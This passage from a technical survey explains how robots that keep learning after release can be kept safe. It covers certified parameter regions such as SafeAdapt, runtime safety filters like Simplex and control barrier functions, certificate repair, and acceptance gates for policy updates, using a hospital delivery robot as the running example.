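Counting updates overestimates how far the vectors have moved, because updates in different directions partly cancel out. The software can instead measure how far each vector is from its released value and pull it back whenever the distance exceeds, say, 0.149. This step, called projection, lets the robot keep adapting for years without leaving the region.

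A limit on each weight has to be much tighter when there are many weights. If a vector has 768 weights and each can move by up to $c$, the vector can move by up to $c\sqrt{768}$, or about $28c$. To keep that below 0.15, no weight may move by more than about 0.005. A limit of 0.05 per weight, like the one in the hospital robot's specification, would be about nine times too loose to protect this decision.

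### From one decision to a neural network

In a neural network, a change in an early layer alters the inputs to every later layer, so the simple formula no longer works. Its replacement, interval bound propagation, gives each parameter a range instead of a single value and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. If the lowest possible score of a safe action is above the highest possible score of every unsafe one, every policy in the region chooses a safe action.

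The computed ranges can be wider than the real ones. Suppose a neuron's value $h$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, the safe action scores $2h$, and the unsafe action scores $h$. The safe action always leads by at least 0.6. But the method treats the two scores separately and gets ranges of 1.2 to 2.8 and 0.6 to 1.4. These overlap, so it can't certify the decision. The method may therefore fail to prove a true property, but any property it does prove holds.

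Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, used these bounds to search for the largest region of parameter values in which a model keeps a required level of performance. A region containing only the released model is trivially safe but allows no learning. The search widens the range of each parameter, with a penalty when the bound on performance falls too low. Computing the bounds takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

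### SafeAdapt

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply this idea to agents that navigate small grids. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a hole in the ice. The developer supplies a function that marks an action as unsafe if it could put the agent in a hole on the next step. The software uses this function to list every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions available there. The researchers then train the policy until its preferred action is safe in every listed state.

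Next, the software looks for the largest box of parameters around this policy, $\theta_0$:

$$\max_{\alpha} \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{a\ \text{safe in}\ s} \pi_\theta(a \mid s) > \frac{M}{1+M}$$

The condition must hold in every listed state $s$ and for every $\theta$ in the box. Parameter $i$ can move by up to $\alpha_i$ in either direction, and $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state.

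With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If the safe actions have more than 2/3 of the probability between them, at least one has more than 1/3, while the unsafe actions share less than 1/3. The agent always takes the most probable action, so it takes a safe one. Below the threshold, the agent can switch from a safe action to an unsafe one even when the safe total rises. For example, if the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and a single unsafe action has 0.40, the agent acts safely. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent takes the unsafe action.

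Any gradient-based learning method can then train the policy on a new task. After each step, the software clips every parameter that has left the box. If a parameter started at 0.80 and can move by up to 0.02, a proposed value of 0.85 becomes 0.82.

In the experiments, the new task had holes in different places from the old one. Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered in the old task but sets no hard limit on those changes.

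| Result after adaptation (%) | Fine-tuning | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4×4 lake: listed states with a safe choice, old task | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Standard 4×4 lake: runs without a fall, old task | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Standard 4×4 lake: goal reached, old task | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Standard 4×4 lake: goal reached, new task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Diagonal 8×8 lake: listed states with a safe choice, old task | 49 | 79 | 100 |
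| Diagonal 8×8 lake: runs without a fall, old task | 0 | 12 | 100 |
| Diagonal 8×8 lake: goal reached, old task | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Diagonal 8×8 lake: goal reached, new task | 100 | 100 | 88 |

On the small lake, fine-tuning left the policy safe in 88% of the listed states, but the agent still fell into a hole in nine runs out of ten, because one wrong choice on the usual route is enough to cause a fall. On the large lake, staying inside its box reduced SafeAdapt's success in the new task. Its success rate there was 88%, which looks like seven successes in eight runs, but the paper reports ten runs for each result, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

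In Poisoned Apple, where the agent must collect good apples and avoid bad ones, every method produced safe runs in the old task. But fine-tuning and EWC left unsafe choices in 7% of the listed states. The runs did not reach those states, so a tester who only watched them would have missed the problem. SafeAdapt removed all of these unsafe choices, but its certificate did not preserve how well the agent did the old task. Its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with ordinary fine-tuning.

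### What the guarantee depends on

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers a dangerous state only if that state is on the list of demonstrated safe actions, so the method assumes a finite number of states and a labelling function that finds every dangerous one. Anisimov and colleagues could meet both conditions because their program had the location of every hole.

The guarantee also covers only the old task. In Frozen Lake, the network's input includes a number that identifies the task, and every state in the list has the old task's number, so the proof covers none of the inputs the agent receives on the new lake. The agent learned to avoid the new holes because falling in ended the run without a reward.

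If a navigation robot's list of dangerous positions came from the training buildings, the proof would show only that the robot would still be safe in those buildings after adapting. To prove that it would be safe in the hospital, the developer would have to map the hospital before release, list its dangerous positions, and train the policy until it chose safely in all of them. The training is necessary because a policy that is already unsafe has no region of safe versions around it.

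Looking one step ahead may not be enough for a robot that can't stop instantly. At 1 m/s, with the reaction time and braking used earlier, the hospital robot needs 0.8 m to stop. If the labelling function covers only the next 0.25 m, a person may come within its range when every available action already leads to a collision, and SafeAdapt can't guarantee anything in a state with no safe action. The function would have to label an action unsafe if the robot could not stop in time after taking it. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving such labels from a shield, a filter that overrides unsafe commands.

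When a requirement concerns an average, the developer can't list every case and has to use a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for this. If the error rate in use must be at most $\delta$, the bound on the error rate in the sample, taken over the whole region, must satisfy

$$\hat\phi \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of independent examples and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With 500 examples and $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so nobody could certify an error rate of 5% even if the sample contained no errors. With 5,000 examples the margin falls to 1.7 points, and the bound must be 3.3% or less. The developer also needs fresh examples for this final check, because a region fitted to one sample will look better on that sample than on others.

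### Changes that need no new check

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, studied agents whose plan is a finite diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram has states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", and arrows with conditions that determine when the agent moves from one state to another. Before release, a model checker searches every reachable state to see whether the plan has the required property. During use, the agent applies learning operators that change the arrows or their conditions. Gordon proves that some operators always preserve certain classes of property, so the agent can use them without rechecking the plan.

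A plan has a property if every sequence of actions it allows has that property. So if the original plan obeys the rule "never enter an operating theatre", every version made only by removing sequences, for instance by deleting arrows, obeys it too. The same changes could break the rule "always return to the charger", because a deleted arrow may have been the only way there. Whether a kind of change is safe therefore depends on the property as well as on the change.

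Adding an arrow can break the rule about operating theatres, but the agent doesn't have to repeat the whole search. Suppose a plan with 10,000 reachable states has passed, and the agent adds an arrow from the linen store to a service corridor. If the plan could already reach the corridor, the set of reachable states is unchanged and the rule still holds. Otherwise, the agent searches from the corridor and can skip the 10,000 states it has already checked.

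Gordon reports that one such incremental method was up to half a billion times faster than checking from scratch. Gains this large are possible because fully checking several cooperating agents is extremely slow. In Gordon's example, two planetary rovers and a lander have two, two and three states, which multiply to 12 joint states. Twenty agents with three states each would have about 3.5 billion. If the incremental check fails, it produces a sequence of actions that breaks the rule, which the agent can use to choose a different change.

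The navigators described earlier don't have a diagram of this kind inside their networks, but a developer could put one around the network, using a fixed program that offers the policy only the doors and corridors on an approved map. Adaptation could then change how the policy ranks these options, or remove some, without a new check, while adding a corridor would require one. The program would keep the robot out of forbidden rooms but would not control its speed in the corridors.

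### Repairing a proof after the building changes

Fast rechecking now exists for some neural controllers too. It uses a barrier certificate, which is a function $B$ that gives each state a number. The number is zero or below at every starting state and above zero at every unsafe one, and it obeys

$$B(x_{t+1}) \le \lambda B(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

If $B$ starts at −2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, its next value is at most −1, and the one after that is at most −0.5. $B$ can never rise above zero, so the robot can never reach an unsafe state.

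A new obstacle makes part of the old safe area unsafe and invalidates the certificate. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that draws a box around the obstacle and repairs the certificate only inside it. The method first keeps the policy fixed and adjusts the last layer of the network that computes $B$. If that fails, it adjusts the policy as well, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. It then checks that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system can cross the edge of the box.

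Lv and colleagues added obstacles one after another in four small control problems, including a pendulum and a car on a hill. Their method handled all of them. It was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining the whole system in the only three cases where retraining finished within two hours, with speedups of about 3.5, 22 and 26. The second and third repairs in each problem took between 11 and 86 seconds, but the first repair for the pendulum took more than 15 minutes, during which a delivery robot would have to wait somewhere safe. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's.

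The size of the box also affects repair. At 60% of the default size, repair failed on both problems shown. At 140%, it succeeded only by retraining inside the box. Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a filter that checks commands during use. Over 200 runs with three new obstacles in one problem, repair took a total of 96 seconds of computing time and the filter took 573.

The repair requires an exact formula for how the system moves and a grid of points that covers the box. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. The positions and speeds of three people in a corridor would alone add more than six variables.

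### Checking a model of the mission

Some requirements concern the chance that a whole mission succeeds, such as finishing a delivery round before the battery runs out. A developer can describe the mission as a set of states with rates of moving between them, and a probabilistic model checker then computes the chance of each outcome. But nobody knows the rates exactly, and they may change.

The method of Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, learns a range for each rate while the robot works. For events that happen regularly, the estimate after $n$ events in time $t$ is

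$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the rate the experts expected and $t_0$ is how much observation time their opinion is worth. Both can be ranges. Suppose experts expect a hospital robot to fail to board the lift between 0.1 and 0.2 times an hour, and their opinion is worth 10 to 20 hours of data. After four failures in 10 hours, the estimated rate lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The model checker uses the whole range, so its answer is a range as well.

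Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains of floating wind turbines and cleans them if necessary. The chance of catastrophic damage could not exceed 5%, and the expected energy use had to fit the remaining battery charge. At the third chain the robot had eight possible plans, depending on which of the last three chains it would also clean, and all eight met both limits. Each failed cleaning attempt used energy and raised the estimated failure rate, so only seven plans met the limits after the first failure and only five after the second. The robot chose one of those five, and its third attempt succeeded.

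The robot had never caused catastrophic damage, so it had no events from which to learn that rate. Zhao and colleagues instead used partial expert beliefs, such as a probability of about 88% that the rate was below a certain tiny value. This is reasonable for a rare event, but it means the 5% limit holds only if those beliefs are about right.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which adaptation can change. Suppose a hospital robot has failed to board the lift 30 times in 300 hours, or 0.1 times an hour, and an update then triples the rate to 0.3. After 10 more hours and three more failures, the estimate from all the data is still only 0.106. The developer could restart the count after every update, but a robot that updates every night would then never have more than a day of data about its current policy.

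The ship study by Vázquez and colleagues applies a similar check when conditions leave the operating domain. In one simulated variant, the chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations reached 99.99% from the worst starting point, against a limit of 95%. Blocking a single situation was enough to meet the limit. In another variant with a similar chance, even blocking four did not help. In the model, a ship that reaches a blocked situation stays there for good, and nothing more can go wrong. This assumption would be false for a hospital robot that stops in front of a fire door.

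The problem is easier if the robot can only switch between settings that the developer has already examined. Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning*, took this approach with an indoor robot that could turn sensors on and off or use a less accurate way of finding its position. They learned from a sample of runs how the settings affected energy use and speed, and kept only the combinations that no other combination beat on both. The model checker considered only these combinations during a mission. A finite list of settings limits what the robot can learn, but an assessor could test each one before release.

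### Large networks and camera images

The policies that Anisimov and colleagues certified have two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons. The bounds get looser as a network gets deeper and wider, and parameters in the early layers affect the bounds most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively "frozen", with almost no room to change. With ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers, they trained the whole network on the first task but only the last layer on later ones.

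DUET is much larger than the certified grid policies, although FSTTA changes only about 6,000 of its parameters. Changing so few parameters reduces the number of ranges to choose but not the number of inputs to cover. In a building with 100 viewpoints, 600 instructions and four possible moves at each step, the robot could have almost 250 million different histories after six moves, even with a single fixed photograph at each viewpoint. In a real corridor the light changes and people walk past, so no list of images would be complete.

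In Frozen Lake, the network receives the agent's exact square. If a real robot's position estimate is one square off, a certified policy will choose a move that is safe for the estimated square but may be unsafe for the robot's actual one. The developer could add nearby positions to the list, but would still need evidence from trials about how large the position errors can be.

### There is no formula for "the correct room"

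A program can check whether the robot is inside an isolation room by comparing its position with a map. It can't check this way whether the robot has gone to the room a porter meant by "the ward", because that depends on what the porter knows, what the robot is carrying and perhaps what the two of them did that morning. If a developer had a reliable formula that turned every instruction into the correct room, the robot could use that formula to choose where to go.

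Benchmarks avoid the problem because every instruction comes with a known goal. A developer could likewise assign goals to 500 stored instructions and prove that every policy in a region makes the right choice for each. This would protect those 500 cases against forgetting. But the porter's next instruction may be worded differently, and the proof would not apply to it.

### A region too small to learn in

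A limit on adaptation that preserves good decisions also preserves bad ones. In the linear example, weight vectors that stay within 0.149 of their released values can change the gap between two scores by at most 0.596 for an input of length 2. Adaptation within that limit can correct a mistake if the wrong action leads by 0.3, but not if it leads by 0.8. A policy that strongly favors the wrong action in a new building would therefore keep choosing it.

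Keeping the robot safe in more places makes the region of allowed parameter values smaller. If a parameter must stay between 0.90 and 1.10 in one building and between 1.05 and 1.25 in another, only values from 1.05 to 1.10 are safe in both.

The largest region isn't always the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their search kept enlarging the region, but the regions that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. The later growth was mostly in parameters that hardly affected the output, while the important ones stayed almost fixed. They therefore save several regions during the search and let the learning method use whichever suits the new task best. They can also direct the search with a few examples of that task, if the developer has them.

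Before release, a developer can check whether a region leaves enough room for adaptation by running the same streams with and without clipping. If clipping removes most of the gain from adaptation, the region is too small. Protecting fewer decisions might allow a larger region, but the developer would then have to rely on trials of each update to check the decisions no longer protected.

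## Can a fixed safety filter make the adapted policy safe enough?

A developer who can't prove anything about the policy can still limit what its commands make the robot do. A safety filter is a fixed component between the policy and the motors that overrides any command that would break a safety condition. The filter stays as the assessor approved it, even if the policy changes every night. Unlike the certified parameter regions, this approach needs no limit on how far the policy's parameters move.

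A filter can greatly reduce the chance that a hospital robot hits a patient, whatever the policy has learned, but it can't make the robot take the medicine to the right ward.

### Switching to a backup controller

The classic design, called Simplex, has a complex controller that performs the task, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation. Using it with an adapting policy is therefore close to its original purpose.

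The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Before release, engineers therefore calculate a set of states in which the backup is certain to keep the machine safe. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use a common form of this calculation:

$$\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s$$

Here $s$ lists how far the machine's position, speed and other variables are from a resting point, and the matrix $P$ comes from the machine's equations of motion. The margin $\Delta$ is 1 at the resting point and 0 at the edge of the certified set. With a single variable and $P = 4$, a deviation of 0.40 gives a margin of 0.36, and a deviation of 0.45 gives 0.19. With a threshold of 0.25, the policy keeps control in the first case and the backup takes over in the second.

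If the certified safe set is much smaller than the true one, the backup controller takes over more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and working out the safe set for its current situation during use.

Nesti and colleagues put Simplex on a small rover in a laboratory corridor. A neural network steered the rover, while a separate part of the computer ran the monitor and the backup. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The thresholds at the sides had to be small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only about 2 m wide. The hospital robot would have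 the same difficulty in corridors 1.8 m wide.

### Making the smallest correction

A filter can also adjust a command instead of handing control to a backup. A control barrier function, $h$, is like the barrier certificate from the previous section with the sign reversed, so $h$ is negative in every unsafe state and the states with $h \ge 0$ form the safe set. The filter allows a command only if the next state satisfies

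$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

A certificate covers one particular policy, whereas the filter applies the condition to each command and therefore works with any policy. If the policy's command $u_\pi$ fails the test, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that passes:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(x_t)$$

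Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, so $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is its distance from the wall in metres. The filter checks a command every 0.1 s and uses $\rho = 0.9$. Driving straight at the wall at speed $v$ lowers $h$ by $0.1v$ per check, so the condition becomes $v \le h$. At 2 m from the wall, $h$ is 1.5 and a command of 1 m/s passes unchanged. At 0.9 m, $h$ is 0.4, so the filter reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s but doesn't change a command of 0.3 m/s. The robot slows down gradually and never gets closer than 0.5 m to the wall.

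Now suppose a person steps out 0.9 m in front of a robot moving at 1 m/s. The filter requires the robot to slow to 0.4 m/s by the next check, but braking at its limit of 1 m/s², the robot can lose only 0.1 m/s in that time. No available command meets the condition, so the developer needs a fallback rule, normally to brake as hard as possible. Such cases can be common. Cao and colleagues found that their own barrier filter often had no solution near the edge of the safe set.

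### Stopping distance and the time an update takes

Whether full braking is enough depends on the stopping distance:

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At speed $v$, the robot travels $v\tau$ during the delay $\tau$ between an obstacle appearing and the brakes engaging, then $v^2/2b$ while braking at rate $b$. At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 1 m/s², it needs $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$ m to stop. If the person 0.9 m ahead stands still, the robot stops 0.2 m away.

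If the same processor is also computing an update, the delay might rise to 0.5 s. The robot then needs 1.0 m to stop and hits the person at about 0.45 m/s. The policy's command and the filter's formula are the same in both cases, so a test with adaptation switched off would not reveal the collision.

The test team should therefore measure the longest delay while updates are running, as part of the check. Nesti and colleagues point out that the software and hardware used for neural networks are designed for good average speed and that their delays can vary widely. If the longest delay is 0.5 s, the robot could slow to 0.78 m/s during updates to keep its stopping distance at 0.7 m. Or it could update only while parked, as the hospital robot does at night.

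Running the filter on its own processor cores is another solution. On the rover, the safe part of the computer had exclusive use of its cores, its memory and the connection to the motors. A message's round trip between the safe part and the other part took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 measurements. The safe part waited at most 100 ms for the network's answer.

The robot needs more room to stop for a moving person than the formula gives. Stopping from 1 m/s takes 1.2 s, including a 0.2 s delay. In that time the robot travels 0.7 m and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m, so the robot has to start reacting when they are 2.6 m apart.

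### A ground vehicle that learned behind a filter

*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a ground vehicle that kept learning while a filter checked its commands. The researchers first trained its policy on 24 drives by a person, 12 passing the obstacles on each side. The vehicle then learned online on two courses. One blocked a side that the person had used, and the other was a figure of eight around two obstacles.

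The policy proposes a nearby point to drive to. The filter predicts the path the vehicle would take and checks the barrier condition at every predicted step. The path must also end in a state where a backup controller could keep the vehicle safe. If the point fails either check, the filter looks for one that passes. Planning ahead like this is called model predictive control.

| Success without a safety violation (%) | One side blocked | Figure of eight | New corner |
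|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before online learning | 85 | 65 | 55 |
| Policy after online learning | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Fixed predictive controller with barrier functions | 100 | 95 | 85 |

On the blocked course, the filter corrected 4.31% of the original policy's commands and 0.68% of those from the policy that had learned online. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Li and colleagues measured both policies' success with the barrier correction switched off, so the first two rows show what the policy had learned, not how well the filter protected it. The fixed controller, whose policy was frozen, failed three times in 20 in the new corner. At least one failure was a collision with the second obstacle, even though the controller used barrier functions.

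The paper's safety theorem explains how this is possible. It assumes that the filter always finds a solution and that errors in the vehicle model are bounded. If each step can leave $h$ lower than the condition requires by up to $\epsilon$, then in the long run $h$ can fall as low as

$$-\frac{\epsilon}{1-\rho}$$

With an error of 1 cm per step and $\rho = 0.9$, a robot that should keep 0.5 m from the wall could come 0.1 m closer. The developer would have to set the clearance to 0.6 m to guarantee 0.5 m.

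Li and colleagues also trained several learners in simulation for a million steps each, with five random seeds. The total score for safety violations during training averaged 0.18 for their full method and 18.22 for a simpler method, Flow-Q-only. Flow-Q-only also got worse at driving, as its success rate without the filter fell from 70% to 42%. With the filter on, 37% of its commands needed correction. Since a perfect filter would have kept both violation scores at zero, these results suggest that safety under an imperfect filter still depends on how often the learner proposes something dangerous.

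### When corrections interfere with learning

Frequent corrections can also make it harder for the policy to improve. When the backup takes over, many different bad commands lead to the same result, so the learner can't tell which are worse. Cao and colleagues showed this with a cart that balances a pole. The task was to hold the cart at the centre, 0.1 m away or 0.2 m away, but the backup always pulled it towards the centre. With ordinary switching and an off-centre target, interventions stopped becoming less frequent after about 20,000 steps, and the learner's estimates of future reward became unstable.

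Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_\pi + \lambda\,u_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)} - 1}{e^p - 1}$$

Here $\Delta$ is again the margin, scaled from 0 to 1, and the learner adjusts $p$, which controls how late the backup's influence grows. Halfway to the edge, $\lambda$ is 0.38 if $p = 1$ and 0.08 if $p = 5$. If the policy commands 1 m/s and the backup commands a stop, the robot moves at 0.62 m/s with $p = 1$ and 0.92 m/s with $p = 5$. At the edge, $\lambda$ is 1 for any $p$, so the backup has full control.

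| Average safety violations in simulation | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Barrier filter with smallest correction | 877 | 17,502 |
| Simplex switching | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 |

The four-legged robot had to collect a virtual package and deliver it over uneven ground without falling. It had nine times as many violations with the barrier filter as with no protection. Cao and colleagues say more tuning might have helped, but the result shows that adding a filter doesn't automatically make a robot safer.

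AutoSafe averaged one violation on each of the two robots when the backup took full control only at the edge of the certified set. Having the backup take over earlier removed these violations. It also lowered the four-legged robot's average reward by 42%, though the reward varied widely between runs.

The hardware test used a cart and pole. A small onboard computer sent 50 commands a second, while a separate workstation computed the updates so that learning didn't delay the commands. In three runs, the cart improved at its task and relied less and less on the backup. This is good evidence that the method runs on cheap hardware, but a cart on a rail has a simple equation of motion and doesn't have to avoid people.

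Blending the policy's actions with the backup's would need care on a navigation robot. If the policy steers left around a trolley and the backup steers right, averaging the two steers the robot straight into it. An agent that moves by picking one of several viewpoints can't blend its moves.

Most of the navigators in the earlier sections learn from human feedback or their own confidence, and a filter can distort their learning too. Suppose the policy heads for a visitor, the filter stops the robot in time, and the delivery then succeeds. ATENA would treat the episode as a success and increase the policy's confidence in all its moves, including the dangerous one. So the robot should record both the proposed and the executed command, as Li and colleagues do, and the update rule should treat a corrected move as a mistake.

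### When the robot's position is wrong

A filter that works from a wrong position can approve a dangerous command. Zongo and Wei (July 2026) studied this in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, using about 65 simulated delivery drones on crossing routes. A trained policy, fixed during the test, commanded each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The drones were supposed to stay 100 m apart, but satellite positioning errors, chosen to make dangerous situations look safe, could reach 60 m in each direction.

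Both filters first work out the most dangerous situation compatible with the measured positions. One then uses a barrier function to override the policy's command. The other gives the worst-case positions to the policy, which then outputs the command.

Overriding commands had almost no effect on safety, whereas correcting the positions cut the average number of near-collisions per episode from 0.24 to 0.02. With perfect positioning, overriding commands raised the average from 0.02 to 0.08. Zongo and Wei suggest that overriding the policy disrupted its plans, because it had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps while the barrier function covered only the next second.

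This result doesn't directly carry over to an adapting robot. Correcting the positions helps only if the policy responds sensibly to danger, and an update could remove that response. As Zongo and Wei note, only the filter on commands can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. A developer could use both, with corrected positions to help the policy and a command filter that still works if the policy gets worse.

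### Verifying the filter before release

If the robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, the robot always remains in such a state, whatever the policy commands. The filter accepts a command only if the robot will be in such a state afterwards, and otherwise the backup acts. This basic proof does not depend on $\theta$, so it covers every adapted policy, as long as the filter's model and sensors are accurate enough.

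To test the filter, the team replaces the policy's commands with the worst ones it could send. Nesti and colleagues drove the rover at a wall with a constant command near its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the speed limits stopped it in time. They threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, which triggered a stop within 100 ms. They also doubled the network's commands to imitate an attack, and the rover reached the end of the course with its speed limited in places.

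A policy that turns sharply at the last moment, or accelerates whenever the filter releases it, may be harder to stop than one that always commands full speed ahead. The team can use an automated search to look for such command sequences.

Sensor errors have to be part of the same tests. If the distance measurement can be wrong by 0.1 m, the filter should subtract 0.1 m from every reading, and the team should try the worst commands with readings that are 0.1 m too long. The sensor may also miss low objects. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a laser-based detector that is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

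$$y \ge kx + b$$

If $k = 0.05$ and $b = 0.1$ m (invented values), a patient lying on the floor, 0.25 m high, is certain to be detected within 3 m, but an outstretched arm 0.08 m high might be missed at any distance. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away and that the sensor works, which is too optimistic for a hospital.

The learner must not be able to change the filter's perception. The rover's monitor used only laser distances and simple calculations, while the camera images went to the untrusted part of the computer. Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety layer may use a learned output only if that output and the learned obstacle detector don't depend on each other. For example, if a network that cleans up images feeds both the detector and the filter, one fault can cause errors in both. Adaptation makes independence harder to achieve because one update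 to a shared network can change several outputs. A learned barrier function also needs its own monitor.

### What the filter leaves to the policy

The main objection is that a robot can pass every check on its commands and still do the wrong thing. It can misread an instruction, go to the wrong room or wait in front of a fire door. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly deal with collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the mission possible, such as whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. For a delivery robot, this check could prevent the battery from running out halfway through a round, but it would not catch a trip to the wrong room unless the filter had been given the room the porter meant.

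Stopping can also be the wrong response. When Bansal and colleagues hid an obstacle in the lane from a simulated car's learned detector, the car without a safety filter crashed in all ten runs. The cars with filters never crashed, but none finished the route, partly because the simulation ended each run when the car stopped. In a separate test, sending the obstacle's position back to the planner let the car finish in many runs. A hospital robot would need a backup that can move it out of a doorway, which is harder to verify than one that only brakes.

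Defenders of filters reply that the backup doesn't have to do the policy's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, because the assurance rests on the verified controller. The developer then has much less to show about the learner, as the hazards listed for the hospital robot illustrate:

| Hazard | What a fixed filter can do | What tests of the policy must still show |
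|---|---|---|
| Hitting a patient at a corner | Limit speed and brake | How often the policy chooses crowded routes |
| Entering an isolation room | Block it with a fixed map and a reliable position | Deliveries still succeed when the filter blocks a shortcut |
| Blocking a fire door | Refuse a planned stop there, if the backup can move the robot away | The robot rarely needs an emergency stop near the door |
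| Moving past the destination | Stop after a distance or time limit | The robot recognises its destination |
| Taking medicine to the wrong ward | Nothing, unless the destination comes from a separate system | The policy follows the instruction |

The reply is convincing for the first two hazards. The filter doesn't change, so the team can test it in thousands of staged encounters without running a month of learning before each one.

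But even for collisions, safety still depends on the policy. Suppose the filter fails in one in 10,000 encounters with a person. If the robot meets 10 people per delivery under the released policy, it has a collision about once in 1,000 deliveries. If it then learns a shorter route through the waiting area, where it meets 50 people per delivery, it has a collision about once in 200 deliveries with the same filter. The developer therefore has to limit how many encounters the policy may cause, or build a filter that is safe enough for the busiest route the robot could learn.

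## When should an update be accepted, and how is it undone?

A safety filter won't detect when an adapted policy starts taking medicine to the wrong ward. The developer can catch such errors early by treating each update as a candidate. The policy in service stays available, and the candidate replaces it only after passing a test called an acceptance gate. The candidate must match the policy in service on overall success and on every skill the developer has already approved, such as boarding the lift or finding intensive care at night.

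The separate check on skills matters because a robot's average score can rise even when it can no longer do some tasks. *SAGE* (2026), a study of software agents that edit their own skills, found that acceptance tests based on an average score can let through updates that cause permanent losses of this kind.

### A gate for a robot arm

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ROBO-COP that uses such a gate. The system controls a robot arm that moves cups, cans and fruit, so the results are only indirect evidence about navigation robots.

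In ROBO-COP, a language model called the orchestrator writes a short program for each task. The program can use scripted motions or call a learned policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The system saves the successful parts of its attempts, even when the attempt as a whole failed. Once it has at least 30 episodes with usable material, a language model decides whether to train a new version of the policy and names up to four skills to improve.

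The candidate then gets a trial period of up to 25 working episodes. The orchestrator tries it first on the skills it should have improved and falls back on the old policy or a scripted motion if it fails. The numerical part of the gate is

$$\mathrm{succ}(W) \ge b - 0.1 \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{new}}(s) \ge r_{\text{old}}(s) - 0.1 \ \text{ for every approved skill } s$$

Here $\mathrm{succ}(W)$ is the success rate during the trial period, $b$ is the success rate over up to 30 earlier episodes with the old policy, and $r_{\text{new}}(s)$ and $r_{\text{old}}(s)$ are the rates at which the two policies finish skill $s$. If $b$ is 0.60 and the old policy finishes 80% of its grasps, the candidate needs at least 0.50 overall and 70% of its grasps. A language model also reviews whether the candidate really performed the skills it was meant to improve. The trial has three possible outcomes:

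- **Adopt.** The candidate passes every check and replaces the old policy. The skills it was trained for join the approved list.
- **Revert.** The candidate fails a check and the old policy stays. A reviewer can end the trial early for a candidate that keeps failing, but can't adopt one early.
- **Too little evidence.** Fewer than five episodes used the candidate, so the system discards it.

The approved list starts empty, so the first candidate isn't checked on skills the original policy already had. The system also skips the check for any approved skill that the candidate used fewer than five times. The developer of a navigation robot could instead start the list with every skill the released policy passed, and delay accepting a candidate until all of them have been tested.

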